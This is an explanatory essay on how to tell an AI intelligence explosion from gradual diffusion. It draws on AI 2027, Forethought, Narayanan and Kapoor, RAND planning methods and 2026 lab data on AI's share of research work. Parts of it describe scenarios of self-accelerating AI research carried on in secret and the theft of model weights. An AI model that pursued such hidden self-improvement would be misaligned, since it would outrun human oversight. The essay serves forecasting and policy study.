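# Signs that would distinguish an AI intelligence explosion from gradual AI diffusion

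## What are the two paths, and who expects which?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the work of building better AI systems, each generation speeds up work on the next, and capabilities rise very steeply. Diffusion is the ordinary process in which people try a technology, firms buy it, and factories, armies and laws change to suit it over years or decades. Many forecasters expect AI to transform society, but they disagree about which process will determine how quickly that happens. In an explosion, the decisive events would take place inside a few companies, possibly within months, and most people would learn of them afterwards. Under diffusion, they would take place in hospitals, ministries and offices, slowly enough to give governments some time to respond.

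### From a lab result to a changed institution

A new AI capability passes through four stages before it changes much: it exists in a lab, a company releases a product built on it, people use the product, and institutions reorganise around it. These stages are lightly reworded from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted the stages from the social-science theory of how innovations spread. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan listed an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it down.

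| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work done with and without AI | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety concerns |
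| Reorganisation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day of release, but few of them may use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. People can also start using AI long before their organisations change how they work. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, which changes little about how a hospital works. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

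Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that adaptation by whole industries takes the longest. He compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and saw large gains only after they rebuilt the shop floor around many small motors.

The two paths differ in which stages set the pace. On the *explosion-driven path*, capability sets the pace. AI that improves AI research produces a self-reinforcing acceleration, and the timing of everything else depends on it. On the *diffusion-driven path*, use and reorganisation set the pace, even if capabilities grow quickly. Rapid progress in the labs is therefore compatible with either path, but the explosion-driven path also requires AI itself to contribute to the acceleration and events outside the labs to follow from it.

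### The case for an explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In a passage that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument is thin, though, because it leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last and how long each round of improvement takes. Most of the modern dispute is about those two quantities.

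In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. They argue that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Those researchers would improve AI software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and everything else except the hardware. Better software would make the automated researchers more capable and cheaper to run, so the next round of improvements would begin with a stronger workforce. But easy ideas tend to run out first, which could slow this process.

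Which force is stronger is an empirical question. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models had been doubling roughly every six months, and judged that software was improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. If that relation held after automation, progress would keep accelerating, and much more advanced systems could follow within months on the same chips. They took two obstacles seriously. Experiments compete for a fixed amount of computing power, and training each new generation of model can take months. They answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that both experiments and training runs need, so the delays could shrink as software improves. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from years when labs were adding chips as well as researchers, so it cannot directly show what research would yield with a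 fixed number of chips.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two possible loops besides software: AI that designs better chips, and AI that, with robots, builds more of them. The delays range from about three months to train a leading model, to many months to bring a new chip design into production, to years to build a factory. The paper gives roughly even odds that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. If it could not, the paper still treats an explosion through all three loops together as plausible, starting at about the pace of progress in 2020–2024 and becoming extremely fast only later.

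The best-known picture of the fast path is the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain trains its models above all to speed up AI research. In early 2026 they let it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. This multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March (when AI takes over coding completely), 10 in June and about 50 in September. It applies only to better algorithms, which *AI 2027* counts as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so the tenfold multiplier in June speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

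Much less happens outside the company at first. OpenBrain keeps its best models private and releases a smaller one to the public in July 2027. The US Defense Department wants the technology early, but its procurement process slows integration. *AI 2027* therefore includes slow diffusion too, but diffusion doesn't determine the scenario's dates.

AI 2027 presented 2027 as the single most likely year for its main milestones. Its authors' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later and have since moved. By November 2025, the median for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply, was 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2035 for Eli Lifland and 2033 for Thomas Larsen.

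### The case for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they expect its effects to take decades. In their later guide, they say impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they reject the common misreading that they predict capabilities will stall. They therefore argue that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis. This makes the position coherent but hard to test, since no benchmark score counts against it.

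Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys a system, and that regulation, liability, habit and the difficulty of getting many parties to change at once slow deployment. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They add that earlier software has already taken the easy gains in most workplaces, so AI seldom speeds up the part of a job that causes the delay. Because a better model doesn't remove obstacles such as licensing rules, they also doubted that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, though they granted that its arrival would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

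Narayanan also holds that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to improve on real roads. If this is right in general, slow adoption limits AI's capabilities as well as its impact, and the feedback loop inside the labs will run short of real-world experience. AI research might be an exception because the labs generate their own data and control their own workflows, which is why Forethought expects automation to come there first.

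AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both the speed limits on AI progress and the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Much of the disagreement depends on whether earlier technologies are the right guide. Factories had to retrain their workers to use electric motors, but an AI that learns a new job as well as a top human does could do much of the adjusting itself, which would shorten the delays that come from human learning. Delays that come from law, physical construction or people refusing to use AI would not obviously shrink.

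The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor count among their influences, applies the diffusion argument to rivalry between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that lasting national power goes to the country that spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy, even when a rival leads in the newest industries. That spread depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers. He judged the United States better placed than China on AI because it is more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists working throughout its economy. He admits that such forecasts are speculative, and the theory applies only if AI is a general-purpose technology.

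### What moves events in each kind of story

Ding and *AI 2027* both write about competition between the United States and China, but on different timescales. Ding describes it running over decades, through universities and ordinary firms, while in the *AI 2027* scenario it runs over months and nearly every government move is a response to something that has happened in a lab. China steals the weights of a model (the numbers that make it work) because the model speeds up research. American officials draw up plans for sabotage, seizure of data centres and arms control once the research multiplier has become too large to dismiss. By August 2027 they are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless, in which case having many engineers would matter little.

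Strategists at national-security think tanks tend to start from the states instead. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper on strategy for artificial general intelligence, names two things humanity needs in order to benefit from AI: a way of living alongside AI that leaves people meaningful agency, and a global security order stable enough to let them build it. The paper has no scenario to compare with the one in *AI 2027*, but its main variable is whether competing powers can keep their relations stable, rather than the speed of research inside the leading company.

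### How the paths combine

The two paths could occur in sequence, with AI spreading like any other technology until AI research is automated and an explosion begins. An explosion that needs robots and new chip factories would also depend on mining, construction and manufacturing, so the speed of diffusion would limit its speed for the first years. It helps to ask separately how quickly AI improves in the labs and how quickly it spreads outside them.

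| | Slow absorption outside | Fast absorption outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress in labs** | Labs pull far ahead while daily life looks much as before | Capabilities and institutions change quickly together |
| **Slow progress in labs** | AI settles down as one more kind of software | Existing models spread, and organisations rebuild around them |

When both are slow, neither path transforms anything soon. Benchmark scores level off, and pilot projects don't lead to wider use. Neither camp expects this. In November 2025, authors from both camps agreed in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would probably match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

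The purest form of the diffusion-driven path would combine slow progress at AI labs with fast adoption across the economy. AI companies would compete on their products and on helping customers install them, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers. Revenue and productivity could rise steeply without any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so an economic boom alone would not indicate an intelligence explosion.

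Where both are fast, the changes are hard to miss. In *AI 2027*, this begins with the public release of a new model in July 2027. Firms then almost stop hiring new programmers, and investors pour money into anything built on the model. Even here, the cause could be unclear for a while, because rapid adoption also brings in the money and chips that speed up research.

Rapid progress inside AI labs combined with slow adoption elsewhere is the hardest case to recognise from outside. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes an extreme version in which a data centre is full of superintelligences but the rest of the world has not changed. Alexander expects companies to release few new models in the middle of an explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster, so the public might not even have very good chatbots.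 Employment figures, company surveys and product launches would all look like gradual diffusion even while an intelligence explosion was under way. The joint statement says that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous, whichever camp is right about how likely they are, and that governments should watch for them.

A much calmer position belongs in the same cell. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of AI's impact will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. (The essay has its own two-by-two chart, which sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its impact.) In medicine, their example, AI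 may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they next want to ask whether testing can become faster too. They also put measuring progress towards self-improving AI first on their research agenda. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that they did not discuss self-improvement much because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence.

Quick progress in the labs and modest change outside them fit both the view that an intelligence explosion has quietly begun and the view that institutions will absorb AI over decades. The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People from both camps looked there for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly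 everything that top humans can, and that if such a system were in use within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

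## What would make an observation favour one path over the other?

An observation favours one path only if it is more likely on that path than on the other. Fast progress in the labs and slow change elsewhere fit both paths, so seeing them together shouldn't change anyone's mind much. People readily accept this principle but find it hard to apply, because they tend to count whatever fits their own view as support for it. Military planners and intelligence analysts worked out ways to resist that habit decades ago, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

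### Where signposts come from

The idea of a signpost comes from a planning method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Army planners had been extending current trends towards a single most likely future, which stopped making sense once the Soviet Union collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) advised them to start from the assumptions behind their existing plans. Planners list the assumptions that matter, ask what could break each one within the period of the plan, and choose signposts that would show it breaking. RAND defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Planners then decide how to prevent the failure or prepare for it.

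A clear signpost has to be both unambiguous and genuine. Dewar and colleagues expected ambiguity to be the harder problem. One plan assumed that the Army would keep a leading role in maintaining stability around the world, an assumption that would fail if the United Nations took over that role. A UN intervention would be a genuine sign, because nobody had a reason to stage one. But it would be ambiguous, because even if the UN stepped into three of the next four conflicts, the Army couldn't be sure that its own role had ended. Dewar and colleagues advised treating each intervention as one corroborating instance, noting the instances that pointed the other way, and judging what collection of instances would settle the matter.

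Dewar and colleagues also retold a case from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and they might not if European countries dropped their informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union reformed and the limit was dropped. They then listed people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was evidence for the reform scenario because a leader who intended no reform would have been unlikely to choose him. Steve Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, also started with scenarios in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate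 AGI Timelines?* He wrote a slow and a fast scenario in early 2025, then derived indicators to tell them apart.

A sign can still mislead if something else would produce it too. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) gives a procedure for this problem. The analyst draws a grid with the rival hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits them all has no diagnostic value, so the analyst deletes it, however strongly it seemed to support the favourite. A fever, for example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Similarly, a rising benchmark score is good evidence that AI is improving, but it often does little to distinguish an intelligence explosion from gradual diffusion, because both camps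 expect improvement.

### How far one sign should move a forecast

Heuer offered a refinement for analysts who want numbers: fill each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing the probability on one path by the probability on the other gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then needs only one multiplication:

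**odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

Someone who gives the explosion-driven path a 30% chance and the diffusion-driven path 70%, leaving other possibilities aside, puts the odds of an explosion at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Seeing something 1.5 times as likely on the explosion-driven path as on the diffusion-driven path multiplies those odds by 1.5, to about 0.64. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability of an explosion is now 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or about 39%. If the observation had been 6 times as likely, the odds would have risen to about 2.57 and the probability to 72%.

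Multiplying the ratios of several signs is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that on either path the appearance of one doesn't make the others more likely. Signs about AI are rarely independent. One strong new model could raise benchmark scores, a lab's use of AI in its own research, and the lab's revenue in the same quarter. If all three signs reflect only that release, the second and third add no evidence. In less extreme cases, the ratio for each new sign must be calculated assuming the earlier signs have already appeared.

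| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 30% |
| One sign with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Three such signs, all reflecting one cause | 1.5 | 39% |
| Three partly linked signs (1.5, then 1.2, then 1.1) | 2.0 | 46% |
| Three independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 | 3.4 | 59% |
| One sign with a ratio of 6 | 6 | 72% |

Five independent weak signs would be needed to outweigh the single strong one. A long list of developments that each slightly favour an explosion is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, especially if most of them result from better models or more chips and so are not independent.

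The absence of a sign is also evidence, and it sometimes counts more strongly against an explosion than the sign's presence would count for one. Suppose, for illustration, that heavy use of AI by lab engineers has a 90% chance on the explosion-driven path and a 60% chance on the diffusion-driven path. Seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the forecast probability of an explosion from 30% to 39%. Not seeing it has a 10% chance on the first path and a 40% chance on the second, so the ratio is 0.25 and the forecast drops from 30% to about 10%.

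The absence of a sign is evidence only if an observer could expect to see the sign. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that a test was coming soon. Heuer criticised them for treating an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one, when India might have been preparing a test and hiding it. Similarly, if companies released few models during an explosion, as Scott Alexander expects, a year with few new products would be about as likely on either path and should hardly change a forecast.

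All these probabilities are judgements, because there is no record of past intelligence explosions to estimate them from. Two people who disagree can still use the arithmetic to find out whether they started from different forecasts or gave the same sign different ratios.

### Four ways that research automation could unfold

The most systematic attempt to find signposts for AI research took place at the July 2025 workshop that led to the joint statement. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half of closed discussions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following January. Participants repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed, so the report describes four such pictures.

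| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, and eventually all of it | A boost of perhaps 20% grows to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times | Almost nothing |
| Fizzle | A growing share of research | The research yields too little to keep improvements compounding, and capabilities level off early | Less and less |
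| Amdahl's law | Only some kinds of work, such as coding and running experiments | It continues at a manageable pace | The work AI can't do, which now limits the whole |
| Expanding pie | One kind of work after another | It may be very fast | New kinds of work that further progress turns out to need |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up some parts of a system brings diminishing returns because the other parts come to limit the whole. The four models aren't strict alternatives, because the dynamics they describe could operate together to different degrees.

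All four models begin with AI doing more and more of the work in AI research, so a report that AI now does a larger share has, on its own, a likelihood ratio close to 1. The models diverge later. An explosion differs from a fizzle in how much progress a given amount of research effort and computing power produces, and from an expanding pie in whether people run out of useful work.

The strength of a sign also depends on which alternative to an explosion someone has in mind, so two people can correctly draw different conclusions from the same observation. Suppose that rapid progress in the labs has a 90% chance under the explosion model, 80% under the expanding-pie model and 30% under the Amdahl's-law model (again, invented figures). For someone whose alternative is Amdahl's law, the ratio is 3, and rapid progress raises a 30% forecast of an explosion to 56%. For someone whose alternative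 is an expanding pie, the ratio is about 1.1, and the same forecast rises only to 33%.

### What the workshop proposed to watch

Participants listed and ranked many possible indicators. Toner and colleagues published fourteen, marking those that seemed especially feasible to collect right away and those that would be especially valuable.

| | Valuable and feasible | Valuable | Feasible | Neither mark |
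|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad AI capabilities** | Tasks that take people a long time | "Messy" tasks; picking up new facts, skills and ideas on the fly | – | – |
| **Benchmarks of AI research skills** | – | – | Software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments | Ideation; strategy and leadership |
| **Signs inside AI companies** | Measurements of research progress; researchers' impressions | Size and sophistication of the tasks staff delegate to AI | Gap between internal and released models | Research spending; employment patterns; which tasks AI research involves |

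Messy tasks have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, or have results that are hard to measure. Much real work is like this, but test designers avoid messy tasks because clean ones are easier to score. One measure of research progress is the computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If this falls faster than before, training methods are improving faster.

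The marks are less helpful for choosing between the paths than they first appear. Toner and colleagues described what many of the indicators could reveal, but they didn't say what reading to expect under each of the four models, so nobody can work out how much more likely a reading is under one model than another. Researchers' impressions received both marks, yet enthusiastic researchers are likely under all four models, and Toner and colleagues concede that impressions sometimes mislead. Whether people keep finding new kinds of work to do in AI research, which is the most direct test of the expanding-pie model, received neither mark. Even a genuine sign can mislead, because companies have reason to share the information that supports what they tell investors.

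Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the labs if AI research became automated. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things, while others expected each new field to need its own costly data. Toner and colleagues traced much of this dispute to sample efficiency (how little data a system needs to learn a new task) and to how far a field depends on serial experimentation, in which each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. They suggested tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, and how well training in simulation carries over to real work. These measurements matter for the explosion-driven path because a feedback loop that improved AI only at AI research wouldn't determine how fast other fields change.

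### How both camps explain away bad news

The workshop found that better data might not settle the dispute in advance, because people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau both held assumptions that let them explain contrary evidence as temporary.

In mid-2025, for instance, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could attribute it to the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that performance would catch up quickly once that software improved.

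The growing share of research tasks that AI can do also fits both paths. Someone expecting an explosion would say that each automated task frees effort for automating the next. But the tasks automated so far may be unusually easy to specify and check, in which case rapid progress through them only brings the labs sooner to the tasks where progress stops. Until the labs hit an obstacle, an observer can't easily tell whether there is one ahead.

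If each camp can add explanations after the event, almost any observation becomes about equally likely on both views, and its likelihood ratio drifts towards 1. But these explanations have testable consequences. If AI was clumsy at using computers because of poor software, scores should have jumped soon after the software improved. If AI has been succeeding only at tasks that are easy to specify, its performance on messy ones should keep lagging. Requiring each camp to state such a consequence, with a date, whenever it offers an explanation would recover some of the lost information.

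### What each camp has said would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the largest concession. In the joint statement that Asterisk published, they accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, is developed and deployed within a decade. This would in principle have an enormous likelihood ratio, but the test is hard to apply because they argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built, even afterwards. The evidence would also come too late to warn anyone.

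The statement's nearer predictions are easier to check, but most of them can't distinguish between the camps because both camps share them. Both thought AI might master every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 by 2027 or 2028. They also thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with most people still in work and AI unable to discover new science independently. If these predictions fail, both camps were wrong. The statement also doesn't specify whether an AI-written mathematical proof counts as new science, so people could already argue about whether the prediction about science has failed.

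Nobody in either camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so continued failure would be weak evidence for either path. Early success would be more informative, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought such flaws would probably be fixed within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

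The original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gave no probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor tried to include predictions that would reveal whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Two of these were that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists both among the predictions that have already failed or soon will.

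The two predictions are hard to refute decisively as worded. Neither gives a date, a margin of victory or a rule about which tools the human team may use. The missing rule matters most, because Narayanan and Kapoor count people's mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so a better AI forecaster could raise the human team's score as well as its own. The outcome would also be only indirect evidence for either path. A superhuman forecaster would weaken the argument that AI has little room to surpass people, but it wouldn't show what sets the pace of events, since ministries could take twenty years to make use of it.

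In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman identified the assumptions behind the slow timeline in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. These include that benchmarks overstate real ability, that AI must learn from real use, that people will adopt it no faster than earlier technologies, and that humans will go on supervising it. Newman reduced them to one prediction, that there is no fast route to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people won't abandon caution and let AI run unsupervised. The choice is hard to test because, if companies did hand over control, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people had ignored their advice. They describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

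The most usable tests came out of a conversation. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, discussed what would undermine Narayanan's claim that AI has to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed several observations, and Narayanan said how much each would move him:

- A small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He would find this "super convincing".
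- By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant works well enough out of the box that he would want to use it. This would significantly change his assessment of how quickly AI will affect the world.
- Inside AI companies, AI systems rapidly gain authority over broad areas, lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. This would be very strong evidence and would change his views on much of what they had discussed.

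Narayanan added a more general test. If developers could produce any real-world skill mostly in the lab, such as driving or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client, that would count heavily against a speed limit. He admitted that his claim is too imprecise for a forecasting site, where every question needs a clear yes or no, but he thinks people can test it by collecting many indicators and judging which worldview fits them better. That is reasonable, though it still lets people explain away evidence, as the CSET workshop found. The assistant test, for example, still needs an agreed error rate before anyone can say whether AI has passed it.

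Transfer from the lab to the world is also hard to measure because, as Cotra pointed out, testers can't tell whether a system has learned something new without knowing what was in its training data, which companies don't disclose. Cotra discussed an experiment in which a model had to learn a language from a phrasebook, but found it unsatisfying because success required much less than fluency.

On the other side, the dated numbers in *AI 2027* are precise enough to be proved wrong, at least by someone with access to a real company's records. Its publisher, AI Futures Project, later checked the scenario against events and found the measurable quantities advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. But a scenario that runs late can still be right about the mechanism. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen each moved their median date for strong AGI two to four years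 later. Revising a forecast is honest, but it also means that no single missed date refutes them. In the joint statement, the three don't say what would refute them, but they do think strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade, so its absence in 2035 would count against them.

Some people who take fast timelines seriously have named more specific conditions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post whose author promises in the title to shorten their timelines radically if the Mythos model really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. This condition specifies the size of the gain, whose work it applies to, and how the author would respond. It still needs a definition of productivity, because staff can write four times as much code without making four times as much progress.

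### Early warnings and late proof

Benchmarks can give early warning, because AI has to be capable of a task before anyone uses it for that task. Signs from inside companies, such as how much work staff hand over to AI, tend to come later but are often better evidence. A high score on a research benchmark would lead to an intelligence explosion only if AI could do the same work under real conditions, labs handed the work over, research as a whole sped up, and the faster research produced AI that sped it up again. The early steps can also happen on the diffusion-driven path, so a high score is about equally likely on both paths. Research that kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips would be stronger evidence, because it would come near the end of this chain and far fewer other things could explain it.

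Waiting for that proof could leave too little time to act. At the pace described in *AI 2027*, figures published six months late would be out of date. Hiring data might lag even further, since a company could sideline its human researchers before it changed whom it employed. Toner and colleagues expect little data on the most sophisticated research tasks, such as setting a lab's direction, until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* argues for leading indicators on the basis of Cotra's forecast that AI will outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work by the early 2030s.

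Dewar and colleagues faced the same trade-off and proposed asking how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee the failure, and how long the response would take. When the response takes longer than the warning allows, planners have to begin before the signpost appears. Their example of a failure with almost no warning was the surprise that anti-tank weapons caused in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. For AI, this suggests acting on weak early signs when the action takes few resources and is easy to reverse, such as collecting better data, and requiring a higher likelihood ratio before taking drastic action.

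Fixing thresholds in advance helps with both kinds of sign. The last step in Heuer's procedure is to write down what future events would change the conclusion, which makes those events harder to rationalise when they come. A usable threshold would name a measurement, a level, a date and someone able to report the result. Each camp would also write down how likely it thought the result was, which would fix the likelihood ratio before anyone knew the answer. The joint statement of November 2025 describes a collaboration on metrics to distinguish its two futures. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They regard such capabilities as necessary but not always sufficient for that transformation, so crossing a threshold would be a harder test of their claims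 about slow adoption but would not refute them.

A badly chosen threshold can remain unmet even as the change it was meant to detect happens. Newman once proposed tracking the share of live issues that AI, rather than people, resolves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Cotra pointed out that once AI can handle one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, so the issues still open are the ones it can't solve. AI could improve enormously while its success rate on the remaining issues barely changed. Thresholds therefore need a fixed set of tasks, or a rule agreed beforehand for replacing tasks.

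## How much of the labs' own research does AI do?

By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI were working more hours than the people who directed them. Both companies began publishing such figures during 2026, and nearly all of them show that AI's share of the work has risen. Labs have to hand work over to AI before it can speed up their research, but they can hand over a great deal and gain little speed. The amount of work handed over is fairly easy to count, but the resulting speedup is much harder to measure, and informed people disagree widely about it even when they look at the same figures.

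### AI's share of code and research tasks

The best-known figure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code itself. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

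Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

Writing code is only part of AI research, so a fuller measure must also cover researchers' other tasks. Economists study automation using O\*NET, a database of American jobs and the tasks they involve, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to help here. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI's researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

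In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own research AI performs. The index's top three levels have the same names as Epoch's. Park (2026) gave the readings for August in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary for software developers.

| Level | What AI does, on Epoch's scale | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
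|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing, a little, or helps with parts while a person drives | Under 10% |
| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | About two-thirds |
| 4: leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | 26% |
| 5: autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

The share at level 4 had been only 1% in March. That is a large rise for five months, but a modest improvement in the model could cause it if many tasks were just below the line between levels 3 and 4. An AI model also does the grading, so, as Park explained, outsiders would need to check the grader or test it against another company's model before relying on the index.

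### Agent hours, spending and success rates

OpenAI has concentrated on how much its researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) added up the running time of coding agents across the research organisation and divided it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

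*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents' total hours were six times those of employees. OpenAI and Anthropic counted different agents and different groups of staff, so the two ratios don't show that Anthropic is further ahead. OpenAI's "researchers", for example, include managers and people who build infrastructure. An agent's hour also isn't equivalent to a person's. In an hour, an agent may finish a day's work or pursue an approach that fails, and a researcher can start several agents on one problem and keep only the best result. The rising ratios do show that staff find agents worth running on a large scale.

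Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success generally rose between January and July across several of these groups. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could inflate the success rates if messy tasks are the hardest to judge.

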